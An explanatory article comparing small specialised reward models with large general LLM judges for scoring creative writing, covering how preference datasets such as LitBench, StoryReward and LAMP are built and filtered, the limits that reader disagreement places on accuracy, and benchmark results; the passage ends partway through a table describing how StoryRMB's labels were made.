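# Small specialised reward models and large general judges for subjective writing

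## Reward models, judges and preference pairs

A reward model is a language model that predicts how people will judge a text. Developers train it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two texts written for the same prompt, with the one people preferred marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Chatbot makers use reward models to steer what their systems write. Most of these are general reward models, trained on pairs that mix chat, safety, code and other tasks.

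More recently, several groups have trained specialised reward models on one kind of writing, often short stories. These models are small enough to run on one graphics card, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. Their makers report that the models agree with readers more often than much larger general models do.

### Why writing has no answer key

A mathematics answer can be checked against a known solution and a program can be run against tests, but a story has no equivalent check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out that two authors can answer the same prompt with different and equally valid stories. Researchers therefore ask for comparisons, because a reader who can't define a good story or score one consistently out of ten can still say which of two is better.

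One alternative is to list what readers value and have a model check texts against the list. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of preference such a list can capture, using 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts. They split preference into four parts: what a program can check, what a written criterion can capture, what only a model trained directly on texts and verdicts can predict, and a remainder of noise and personal preference. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, at least 85 per cent of the preference they could predict could be put into words. In a group of fields that includes creative writing, the figure was 61 to 85 per cent. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap but don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. A list of criteria seems to leave out part of what readers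 respond to, and preference pairs include that part without anyone having to describe it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual design gives each text one number. Developers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and train the whole on preference pairs. To turn two scores into a probability they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

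P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = score of chosen − score of rejected

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln P

Suppose the model scores the chosen story 1.2 and the rejected story 0.2. The gap is 1, the probability P of the correct outcome is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If the scores are tied, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The strength of each pair's correction to the model is 1 − P, so the pair in the wrong order has nearly three times the effect of the pair in the right order (0.73 against 0.27). These corrections shape the scores over tens of thousands of pairs.

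The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability as any other pair one point apart, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another text's score. Giving each text one score also puts all texts in a single ranking, which cannot represent two groups of readers who want opposite things. The loss does not measure quality, so if longer stories tend to win in the training pairs, rewarding length lowers the loss just as rewarding a good plot would. A surface feature that lowers the loss in this way is a stylistic shortcut.

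Most tests of reward models report static accuracy, the share of fixed, labelled comparisons that the model gets right. A Bradley-Terry model gets a pair right when it scores the chosen text higher than the rejected one, by any margin.

### Generative reward models and LLM judges

A generative reward model reads both texts together and writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, either immediately or after some written reasoning. The version without reasoning is easy to train because it only has to learn the correct letter. Reasoning is harder to teach because preference pairs don't include any, so Fein's group had a larger model, GPT-4.1, write explanations for their reward model to imitate.

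In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own reasoned judgments. They sampled eight judgments for each pair of answers, used the human label to sort them into right and wrong, and trained the model to make the right ones more likely relative to the wrong ones. Because all eight were sometimes right or all wrong, they also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and collected the argument it produced each time. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a similar model for stories, trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with human preferences and the consensus of stronger models as its targets.

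An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or score texts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common type of generative reward model, while *RightDiff* (2026) lists the two as separate families. The distinction matters for writing because a generative reward model has learned from preference pairs, but an LLM judge has had no further training for the task. The judge's accuracy depends on its instructions and on which text comes first. Fein and colleagues tested several prompt templates on 500 training pairs before choosing one, and ran every comparison in both orders.

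The compute needed to run a reward model or judge depends mostly on how much text it writes. A Bradley-Terry model reads each story once and writes nothing. The baseline in *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) was an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model that wrote about 580 to 720 tokens (word pieces) per verdict and was run five times per comparison to take a majority vote. Replacing the written reasoning with a much shorter sequence of internal states cut judging time six- to sevenfold at similar accuracy. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that a fast mode made its judge 12 to 13 times faster with a marginal loss of performance.

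The gap is wider for a large commercial model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares a small trained scorer with Claude Sonnet 5 as a prompted judge, at October 2026 prices. The judge cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items and took 7 to 10 seconds per item, while the scorer cost $0.06 to $0.73 and took about 0.3 seconds. The items were records of AI agents' steps, not prose, so only the order of magnitude carries over. Picking the best of 16 stories for each of 1,000 prompts takes 16,000 scores, or 15,000 comparisons if a judge compares the stories in a knockout tournament. At those rates, the scorer would cost $1 to $12 and the judge $160 to $410.

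The main upfront expense of a specialised model is collecting tens of thousands of human labels, unless suitable ones already exist. Training is cheap by comparison. Fein's group took between three hours and a day to train each model on a machine with eight graphics cards.

### Three differences inside one comparison

Comparing a small specialised reward model with a large general judge mixes three differences. The models differ in size, usually only the specialised model has been trained to judge, and its training pairs come from the same domain as the test. If the specialised model wins, any of these differences could be the reason.

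Three studies let us partly separate the effect of specialised training from that of model size, because each also tested a small model without the training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model got right. Guessing would score 50 per cent in every row except the last, where the model had to pick the best of four stories and guessing would score 25 per cent. The last row comes from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a specialised reward model called StoryReward.

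| Study | Small model, untrained | Small general reward model | Small model trained on the domain | Large LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, stories | 58 | not tested | 78 | 73 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Ye and colleagues, text creation | 53.6 | not tested | 69.4 (Bradley-Terry), 72.4 (generative) | 55.6 (GPT-4o) |
| Xia and colleagues, stories | 24.3 | 31.0 | 61.4 | 66.3 (GPT-4o) |

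In the Ye row, replacing the small untrained model with GPT-4o gains 2 points, while training the small model gains 16 to 19. That training taught both judging and the domain, so their effects can't be separated. They can be partly separated in the Xia row, where all three small models are versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The one trained on general preference pairs beats the untrained one by about 7 points, and the one trained on story pairs beats the general one by another 30.

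Other general reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored anywhere from 14.9 to 49.7 on the same test, so the 7-point difference is specific to one general model. The result also depends on the starting model. The Llama version of StoryReward scored below GPT-4o, but a version built on Qwen3-8B, which scored 53.5 without training, reached 75.0 and scored above GPT-4o.

The effect of size alone is hard to test because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameter counts. The cleanest comparison comes from outside fiction. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues scored reward models against 16,038 public votes on chatbot answers. On the hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Athene, a general reward model, matched 64.6 per cent of votes, and the 70-billion version matched 66.6 per cent.

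So performance appears to depend mostly on training with pairs from the domain, and little on model size. But the large judges in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

### Where the labels come from

A reward model can only learn what its labels measure, and the labels for writing come from votes, from experts or from other models.

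Votes include upvotes on a forum, readership counts and choices on a comparison site. Spangher and colleagues call these judgments "found" when readers leave them in the course of ordinary reading, and "elicited" when a researcher asks for them. Found votes are plentiful, but they measure popularity with a particular audience, along with whatever else makes people click. Fein and colleagues, whose labels come from Reddit, acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

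Experts can create preference pairs by comparing texts or by editing them. For the test set in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, 11 annotators scored texts from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. Labels like these measure clear differences under a shared rubric and exclude contested pairs. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on pairs made by having professional writers revise a model's drafts, with the revision as the chosen version. Such pairs measure the removal of faults that editors see in machine prose, such as clichés and needless exposition. They contain little information about invention, because both versions have much the same content.

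Expert and general readers prefer different prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed short literary excerpts to 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Each comparison paired a human writer's excerpt with an AI's. When the AI had only a prompt to work from, MFA-trained readers' odds of choosing its excerpt for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human's. For general readers, the ratio was 1.82. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges explain their choices by praising writing that flows and is easy to follow, while experts talk about perspective and interiority. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar division between a mostly lay group, which weighs readability and lexical variety, and a mostly expert group,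 which weighs theme and expressive style. A reward model trained on one group's labels would often mispredict the other group's preferences.

Verdicts from other models are the cheapest labels. Xia's group obtained part of their training data by having one language model write two stories and another pick the better. These labels record the judging model's choices, including its errors, which can be frequent. In one set of paired human and AI passages that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled, GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

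### How reader disagreement caps accuracy

Suppose 73 of every 100 readers prefer story A to story B, and the label comes from one reader drawn at random. The best strategy for any judge is to pick A every time, which will match the label 73 per cent of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explicitly treats a label as a random draw from the population, an assumption most work on reward models makes without discussion. The Bradley-Terry probability fits this view well. A model that outputs 0.73 for this pair is exactly right about the readers, even though its choice of A will disagree with 27 per cent of the labels.

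Suppose a test set is half easy pairs, on which readers split 90 to 10, and half hard pairs, on which they split 60 to 40. A perfect judge, which always picks the majority's preference, matches a single reader's label 75 per cent of the time. Two random readers agree only 67 per cent of the time, because either can differ from the majority. If each label is the majority verdict of three readers, the perfect judge's score rises to 81 per cent.

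If two random readers agree at rate a, the ceiling therefore lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Pairs of annotators in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) agreed on the better story 76.8 to 84.8 per cent of the time, which puts the ceiling for a single annotator's label between 77 and 92 per cent. This range is rough because there were only three annotators.

General readers can disagree about writing quality far more than MFA-trained readers do. The study of both groups reports agreement as kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the AI texts came from plain prompting, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. With fine-tuned AI texts, it was 0.67 and 0.12. If both options are about equally popular, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree 54 per cent of the time, and no judge could match individual labels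 more than about 64 per cent of the time. A model therefore could not reach 78 per cent accuracy on such labels. It could reach that accuracy on Reddit vote totals, which pool many readers, but it would then be predicting what a crowd will favour rather than what a given reader will.

A result above the estimated ceiling should raise suspicion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, treats such a result as a sign that the estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the protocols may not match. It has a fixed rule against explaining the result as "superhuman" performance.

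Ideally, a reward model would give two texts similar scores when readers disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that general reward models' score gaps were about as large on these contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. The model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on expert edits did better. On its scale of 1 to 10, a single expert preferred the higher-scoring text 55 per cent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. The majority of three experts agreed with the model more closely than individual experts did, as one would expect if part of the remaining disagreement is personal taste.

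### How developers use the scores

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n texts for one prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Xia and colleagues did this with 16 stories per premise. In policy training, the developer adjusts the writing model, known as the policy, until it produces texts that the reward model scores highly. This risks over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

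## How large preference datasets for writing are built

Human labels are the main expense in building a specialised reward model. Xia and colleagues spent about $10,000 on annotators and annotation software for a test set of 1,133 items, each a choice among four stories. At that price, 40,000 items would cost about $350,000. Builders of large training sets therefore collect judgments readers have already made, or construct pairs in which they can assume which text is better.

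Large preference datasets for writing have existed since at least 2022, when *StoryER* introduced 100,000 ranked story pairs, along with 46,000 ratings and comments on aspects such as a story's opening and its characters. Three more recent datasets differ in where their labels come from. LitBench uses votes on a Reddit forum. StoryReward's training set combines four kinds of pairs, most of which include text from language models. LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) consists of machine-written paragraphs that professional writers edited.

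| Pairs | Number | Chosen text | Rejected text | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 43,827 | human story | human story | forum votes |
| StoryReward, back-generation | about 6,000 | human story | human story | readership |
| StoryReward, rewriting | about 30,000 | human story | the same story, partly rewritten by a model | assumption that the original is better |
| StoryReward, continuation | about 10,000 | model's story, guided by a human one | model's story, unguided | assumption that guidance helps |
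| StoryReward, model-written | about 47,700 | model's story | model's story | a larger model's verdict, or the size of the writing model |
| LAMP | 1,282 | paragraph after editing | paragraph before editing | the editor's changes |

### LitBench: votes from a story forum

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post story ideas, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the replies they like. The forum holds more than a million stories. Any two replies to the same prompt could form a preference pair, in which the story with the higher vote total is the chosen one.

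Raw vote totals would make poor labels, because a story can get more votes by luck or because it was posted earlier. Fein and colleagues first discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, whose totals are mostly noise. They also discarded stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words).

They then required the gap between two stories to be at least 25 per cent of the winner's votes, so no chosen story has fewer than 14 votes. Against a story with 10 votes, a winner with 13 leads by only 23 per cent of its total, while a winner with 14 leads by 29 per cent.

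The same percentage margin is weaker evidence of a real preference when there are fewer votes. Suppose votes arrive independently and two stories finish on 14 and 10. The gap of 4 is smaller than the typical random variation, which is about 5 (the square root of 24). Without other information about the stories, the chance that readers really prefer the leading one is about 79 per cent. At 140 votes against 100, the proportional gap is the same but the chance is more than 99 per cent. Many of LitBench's rejected stories have close to 10 votes, so some of its labels are probably wrong even about what the forum's own readers liked.

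Fein's group also required the chosen story to be the later of the two. An earlier story has longer to collect votes, so it may win because it had more readers. When the later story wins, extra time can't explain its lead. This rule discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those in which it was better. It also doesn't control for other advantages, such as a busier posting hour or a well-known author.

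### Removing the length bias

After these steps, the chosen story was the longer one in 65.25 per cent of pairs. A program that always picked the longer story would therefore have achieved the same accuracy, and a reward model could learn this shortcut too.

To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetric. For example, if the chosen story is about 200 words longer in 900 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 500, deleting 400 of the 900 leaves 500 on each side. The longer story then wins half the time at any given length difference, so the word-counting program scores about 50 per cent. So does any other rule based only on the length difference, such as picking the longer story unless it is more than 500 words longer.

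The shorter response won in only 34.75 per cent of pairs, so this balancing could keep at most 69.5 per cent of all pairs. If the 65.25 per cent figure describes the training set, that set had at least 63,000 pairs before pruning.

The pruning balances the difference in length between the two stories in a pair, but not the lengths themselves. If readers prefer stories of about 600 words, a 600-word story will beat both a 300-word story and a 900-word one. Those two pairs have opposite length differences, so they balance each other and both stay in the dataset. A program that picks whichever story is closer to 600 words gets both right. One could check for this by training a model on only the two word counts and seeing whether its accuracy exceeds 50 per cent.

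Fein's group separately applied the same steps to the test set, because an unbalanced test can hide a length bias. A hypothetical model might be right 95 per cent of the time when the longer story won and 45 per cent when the shorter one did. It would score about 78 per cent on a test where 65.25 per cent of winners are longer, but 70 per cent on a balanced test.

The finished training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, nearly all of them from 2014 to 2022. The test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 stories, all from 2023 or later. Each training story appears in 1.7 pairs on average, so the training set contains less information than 43,827 independent pairs would. Fein and colleagues published the vote totals and posting times for both stories in every training pair, so other researchers can apply a stricter margin.

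### What the LitBench labels reward

Fein and colleagues also examined what distinguishes preferred stories from rejected ones in the surviving labels. They converted the difference between the two stories in each pair into a list of numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses them as a few interpretable features. A simple model using 32 of these features predicted 61.2 per cent of held-out labels.

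Chosen stories tended to have more of the protagonist's inner thoughts, more commentary on their own storytelling, and more witty or darkly comic dialogue. Rejected stories tended to have more first-person narration that stayed within the narrator's own view, and more long passages of world-building. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and found that chosen stories often had a twist or a punchline, while rejected stories were often dry or confusing but did not typically have grammatical errors.

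Fein's group take this as evidence that the labels reflect writing quality as well as popularity. But their method used only the text, so it could not have detected an effect of the author's reputation or the hour of posting. The features it found could also reflect one forum's taste. Readers who come to Reddit for short, clever stories may well reward punchlines more than readers of literary magazines would.

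### StoryReward: mostly assumed winners

Xia and colleagues collected human stories from r/WritingPrompts and from Douban, a Chinese website, and built pairs in four ways.

**Premise back-generation.** Two Douban stories rarely answer the same prompt, so Xia's group paired stories first and then had GPT-4o write a premise that could have led to both. The stories in each pair shared a genre label or came from the same author's column. The group labelled the story with more readers as chosen and dropped pairs with very little readership, which left about 6,000 pairs.

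Humans wrote both texts in such a pair, and the label comes from real behaviour. But neither author was writing for the premise, and because people decide whether to open a story before reading it, a good title or a well-known name can win readers for a weak story. Xia and colleagues don't describe controlling for posting time or length, as LitBench does.

In **prompt-guided rewriting**, the chosen text is a story written by a person, and the rejected text is the same story after a language model has rewritten part of it, such as the ending. Because most of the story stays the same, a reward model can't tell the two apart by their subject or setting. The method produced about 30,000 pairs.

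Xia and colleagues describe the rewrites as deliberately damaged, with altered motives, broken causal links or simpler language, but most of the example prompts they print don't ask for damage. One asks the model to rewrite the ending to match the earlier style and keep the characters' motives consistent. Others ask for more poetic narration, or for more inner conflict to make a passage vivid. A model that did this well would improve the story, but its version would still be labelled as rejected. The label therefore depends on the assumption that a human original is better than a machine's rewrite, whatever the prompt asked for.

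The group checked that assumption on 20 samples. Even if all 20 came out as expected, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

In **human-guided continuation**, a language model writes both stories in each pair, but only one draws on a human story. In the example prompts, the guided model receives the title and opening of a human story and instructions to rewrite and extend it, keeping its plot, characters and tone. The unguided model receives only the title. The guided story becomes the chosen one. This method produced about 10,000 pairs, and the group again checked 20 of them.

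Xia's group adopted this method after a first version, which used the human stories as the chosen texts, performed badly. Because a model now writes both texts in each pair, they should differ mainly in the quality of the plot and characters. But the two prompts differ in other ways too. For example, a model that expands an existing opening may well write at a different length from one that invents a story from a title, and length could then also predict the label.

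**Model-written pairs.** In the remaining pairs, models wrote both stories. The group used three pairings of a smaller and a larger model, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For some pairs, a larger model judged two stories by smaller models. For others, each model wrote one story, and the larger model's story was automatically labelled as the chosen one.

Labelling by size is correct only when the larger model writes the better story. It probably does so more often than not, but some labels will be wrong. The printed prompt for these stories also asks for continuous, highly detailed, introspective fiction with an ambiguous ending. If the group used that prompt throughout, these pairs provide little evidence about comedy, dialogue or plain prose.

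Xia and colleagues give the total as roughly 100,000, but their dataset table lists 93,729 training pairs, averaging 2,802 words. The first three methods account for about 46,000 of these. In the remaining 47,700 or so, 51 per cent of the set, models wrote both stories without any human material. When the continuation pairs are included, both sides are machine prose in about 62 per cent of the set. Only the 6,000 back-generation pairs, about 6 per cent, are based on what readers did. From the rest, a reward model learns either the group's assumptions about who writes better or another model's preferences.

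### LAMP: edits by professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, object to the usual practice of showing people two machine-written texts and asking which is better. The texts can differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why someone preferred one, and both may be bad. When an expert edits a text, the two versions differ only where the expert saw something to improve.

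The researchers started from published paragraphs, about three-quarters of them fiction from the *New Yorker* and the rest mostly travel and food writing from the *New York Times*. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question that the paragraph could answer, and the researchers removed questions that were badly formed or too specific. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the questions with a new paragraph, averaging about 205 words. The prompts already told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so the faults that remained were ones that prompting had failed to remove. The published paragraphs were used only to produce realistic questions and do not appear in the preference pairs.

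Before the main round of editing, eight writers with training in creative writing edited 25 paragraphs each and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers then edited the whole set and assigned each change to a category. They made 8,035 changes, between seven and eight per paragraph, and labelled only 10 of them "other". This suggests the categories cover most of what such editors notice, although the writers had studied examples of all seven before they began.

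Some edits in LAMP invent new material rather than only removing faults. One draft described a regular visit to a Japanese restaurant, with conversation mingling with the clinking of chopsticks. The editor replaced that description with a father-daughter dinner and gave the scene a reason by adding that the two have been coming for two years, since the mother died. A reward model trained on LAMP can therefore learn a little about invention, but only at the scale of a phrase or sentence.

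The editors also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after their changes. The researchers then put the scores on a common scale, on which one paragraph, about a narrator waiting in a car during a storm, rose from 3.3 to 7.0. Because the editors were marking their own work, the second score was almost certain to be higher, and the size of the increase partly reflects how pleased they were with their changes.

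LAMP's writers earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. At that rate of $4 a pair, a dataset with as many pairs as LitBench would cost about $175,000, even with texts less than half as long as LitBench's. Five of the 18 writers edited 57 per cent of the paragraphs, so a model trained on LAMP will learn their habits more than those of the other writers.

LAMP had 1,057 paragraphs in 2024 and 1,282 by 2025, when Chakrabarty and colleagues used it to train reward models. They used 1,000 for training, 67 for tuning and 215 for testing. Each paragraph comes in two versions, and the 1,000 training pairs produced up to 4,000 examples. In half of these, the model picks the better of the two versions, with each pair shown in both orders. In the other half, it scores a single version.

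Reversing the order stops the model from learning that the better text tends to come first or second, but it adds no information about writing. The scores do, because they record how much better the editor thought the new version was. On the group's own benchmark, their small model reached 67.7 per cent when trained on comparisons alone, 73.4 per cent on scores alone and 74.3 per cent on both. But nearly all the gap between the first two figures comes from one of the benchmark's five parts, which has only 72 distinct pairs, so the advantage of scores is uncertain.

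LAMP also has no prose that a person wrote from scratch. To score such prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, giving each a 10, and 80 that creative writing students had published in literary magazines, giving each a 7.5. No reader scored these paragraphs individually. The researchers chose 7.5 because it is halfway between an average score of 5 and the maximum.

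### Testing LitBench's filters

LitBench's filters discard most of the available pairs. To check whether this filtering helped, Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on two larger, less strictly filtered versions of the data and evaluated it on LitBench's length-balanced test set.

The same model reached lower accuracy on two larger, looser versions of the dataset than on the curated set. One version had 395,000 pairs, about 9 times as many as the curated set. It kept the ten-vote minimum and a vote margin but ignored which story was posted first, and accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. The other had 1.03 million pairs, about 23 times as many as the curated set. It kept the rule about posting order and a vote margin, but had neither the ten-vote minimum nor the length pruning. Accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent, and the model strongly preferred the longer story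 in most comparisons.

Extra pairs clearly did not make up for the missing filters. It is harder to say which filter mattered most, because each looser version dropped more than one. The 395,000-pair version also lacked the length pruning. The million-pair version scored 5 points higher than the 395,000-pair version, even without the ten-vote minimum. This suggests that posting order matters more than the minimum, but the million-pair version was also 2.6 times as large.

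The test set also favours models trained on the curated data, because it went through the same filters and the later story therefore won in every test pair. Early stories may differ from late ones in ways unrelated to quality. For instance, a reply posted within minutes is likely to be a quick joke. A model trained without the posting-order rule would learn to favour whatever early winners have in common, but the early story always loses in this test. Some of the shortfall at 65 per cent could therefore come from a mismatch between training and test pairs rather than from worse labels. It would be fairer to test the filters against the choices of readers who compared stories side by side without seeing votes or dates.

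### Replacing StoryReward's sources

Xia and colleagues tested their recipes by removing one at a time. To keep the training set the same size, they replaced the removed pairs with new ones in which a larger model's story beat a smaller model's. They then retrained the Qwen version of StoryReward and tested it on their best-of-four benchmark.

The average scores reported for the reduced training sets do not match the detailed results beside them. The benchmark has 1,133 items, grouped by which of five qualities best separates the winner from the rest: coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency or relevance. Weighting each group's score by the number of items in the group reproduces the reported average for the full training set, to within rounding, but not the averages for the three reduced sets.

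| Training set | Printed average | Recomputed average | Change from full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 75.0 | 75.1 | |
| Back-generation replaced | 73.9 | 75.0 | −0.1 |
| Continuation replaced | 72.8 | 73.7 | −1.3 |
| Rewriting replaced | 69.9 | 69.4 | −5.6 |

When the five groups count equally, the score is 74.2 with no pairs replaced, 75.0 with the back-generation pairs replaced, 73.6 with the continuation pairs replaced and 69.3 with the rewriting pairs replaced. Either way, replacing the back-generation pairs doesn't measurably lower the score, and replacing the rewriting pairs lowers it by about five points. With 1,133 items, a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop from replacing the continuation pairs could be chance, but the drop from replacing the rewriting pairs almost certainly isn't.

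Replacing the only pairs based on readers' behaviour made no difference to the average, but they were the smallest group, so this changed just 6 per cent of the data. Rewriting pairs made up about a third. Per 10,000 pairs replaced, the loss was 0.1 points for back-generation, 1.3 for continuation and 1.9 for rewriting. Most of the apparent gap between rewriting and continuation arises because there were three times as many rewriting pairs.

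The averages also combine large gains and losses. Without back-generation, accuracy fell by 8 points on the creativity items and 5 on fluency, but rose by 7 on characterisation, 6 on relevance and 5 on coherence. Replacing continuation produced a similar pattern. Accuracy fell with all three reduced sets by 8 to 11 points on creativity and 5 to 9 on fluency.

Each of the three reduced sets contained thousands more pairs in which the larger model was automatically labelled the winner, and those pairs may have hurt performance. When the group replaced the rewriting pairs, the share of the training set with no human material rose from 51 to 83 per cent. The experiment shows that 30,000 rewriting pairs are more useful than 30,000 extra pairs labelled by model size, but not how StoryReward would perform if the group removed the rewriting pairs without replacing them.

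The benchmark may also suit the rewriting pairs especially well. In 509 of its 1,133 items, the correct answer is a human story presented with three machine-written ones. In every rewriting pair, the preferred text is a human original and the rejected text is a machine-altered one. Part of the five-point benefit could therefore come from the model learning to recognise human prose. Scoring each reduced training set separately on items with and without a human story would help show whether it does.

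### The effect of dataset size

Neither group reports training on a random half or tenth of its own curated pairs. So it is unclear whether LitBench's 43,827 pairs are far more than a reward model needs, or whether another 40,000 of the same quality would raise accuracy further. Anyone planning a new dataset needs to know this to decide whether to spend money on more labels or on better ones.

LitBench's experiment changed dataset size and quality together, since the looser sets were also larger. StoryReward's experiment kept the size fixed but changed the kind of pair. LAMP shows that 1,000 pairs can be enough to train a useful model of how experts edit short paragraphs, but its texts, labels and tests all differ from those of the story datasets, so it gives little evidence of how many story pairs are enough.

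Two inexpensive experiments would separate the effect of dataset size from that of data quality. One is to train models on progressively larger random samples of the curated LitBench pairs. The other is to train a model on 43,827 pairs drawn at random from the 395,000 loosely filtered ones and compare it with a model trained on the same number of curated pairs. The curated pairs are public, and training a small model on them takes only hours.

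## Results on benchmarks made by the reward models' own authors

The groups that built LitBench, StoryReward and LAMP each tested their reward models on their own benchmark, and each reports that its best model beat every LLM judge in its main comparison. The lead over the best judge was 5 percentage points on LitBench, 9 on StoryRMB (a best-of-four benchmark from Xia and colleagues) and 10 on the Writing Quality Benchmark (from Chakrabarty and colleagues).

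All three leads are too large to be sampling error, but the LitBench lead is the most straightforward. On StoryRMB, a language model prompted differently matches the reward model. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, the lead comes entirely from the two datasets, out of five, that most resemble the training data.

### LitBench

In the LitBench test, a model has to pick the story with more votes from each of 2,480 pairs. The stories average 550 words, and the pairs are balanced for length, so always picking the longer story is no better than guessing.

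For each model family among their ten LLM judges, Fein and colleagues used the most accurate of six prompts. Three of the prompts were about predicting which story would get more votes on Reddit, and the other three were only about quality. Every judge wrote an explanation of its choice before giving a verdict.

| Model | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on LitBench (Bradley-Terry) | 78 |
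| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on LitBench (generative) | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.1 |

Training raised Llama's accuracy by 20 points. Without training, the small models were weak judges, slightly less accurate than even the 32-feature model that Fein's group fitted to study the labels.

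A score's standard error is the typical size of the error from testing on a limited sample. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. On 2,480 pairs, the standard error is 0.8 points for a score of 78 per cent and 0.9 points for Claude's 73.1 per cent. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, or less if both models tend to miss the same pairs. A gap of 5 points is therefore about four standard errors.

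That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but many stories appear in more than one pair (the 2,480 pairs contain only 3,543 different stories). Even if this overlap halved the effective number of pairs, the gap would still be nearly three standard errors. The 78 per cent is slightly inflated because it is the best result among several trained models, but Claude's score is also the best of ten.

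The trained models predict Reddit votes better than Claude does, but this doesn't show that they judge writing better. They were trained on 43,827 examples of Reddit users' preferences, while Claude had at most a description of those preferences. In some of the pairs Claude got wrong, it may have picked the better story while users voted for the funnier one.

Noise in the votes also limits how high a model can score. A label decided by 14 votes to 10 is right only about 79 per cent of the time, so if most test pairs were that close, a score of 78 per cent would leave almost no room for improvement.

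The final version of the paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It repeats the main results from the July 2025 version, including the scores of all ten judges, and adds no newer judges. It also includes two additions, the analysis of what the labels reward and a test of the best LitBench model on the Writing Quality Benchmark's datasets, and slightly revises the figures from a study with human readers.

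### How StoryRMB's labels were made

Each of StoryRMB's 1,133 items contains a premise and four stories, which average about 3,000 words. A model has to give the labelled winner the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Xia's group used language models to help develop premises for 624 of the items. The group started from themes such as free will, political power, memory and moral dilemmas, and built each premise around a conflict or reversal. In one, a philosopher discovers that the evidence behind a lifetime's work is false. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-Long and a version of Grok each wrote a story for every premise.

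The other 509 items use prompts from r/WritingPrompts. In each item, three of the four stories come from language models, and a person posted the fourth in reply to the prompt. The group chose the winners in three ways.

| Items | Share of benchmark | Stories | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 45% | one human, three machine | assumption that the human story is best, confirmed by annotators |
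| 394 | 35% | four machine | language models' scores, checked by annotators |
| 230 | 20% | four machine | annotators' own scores |

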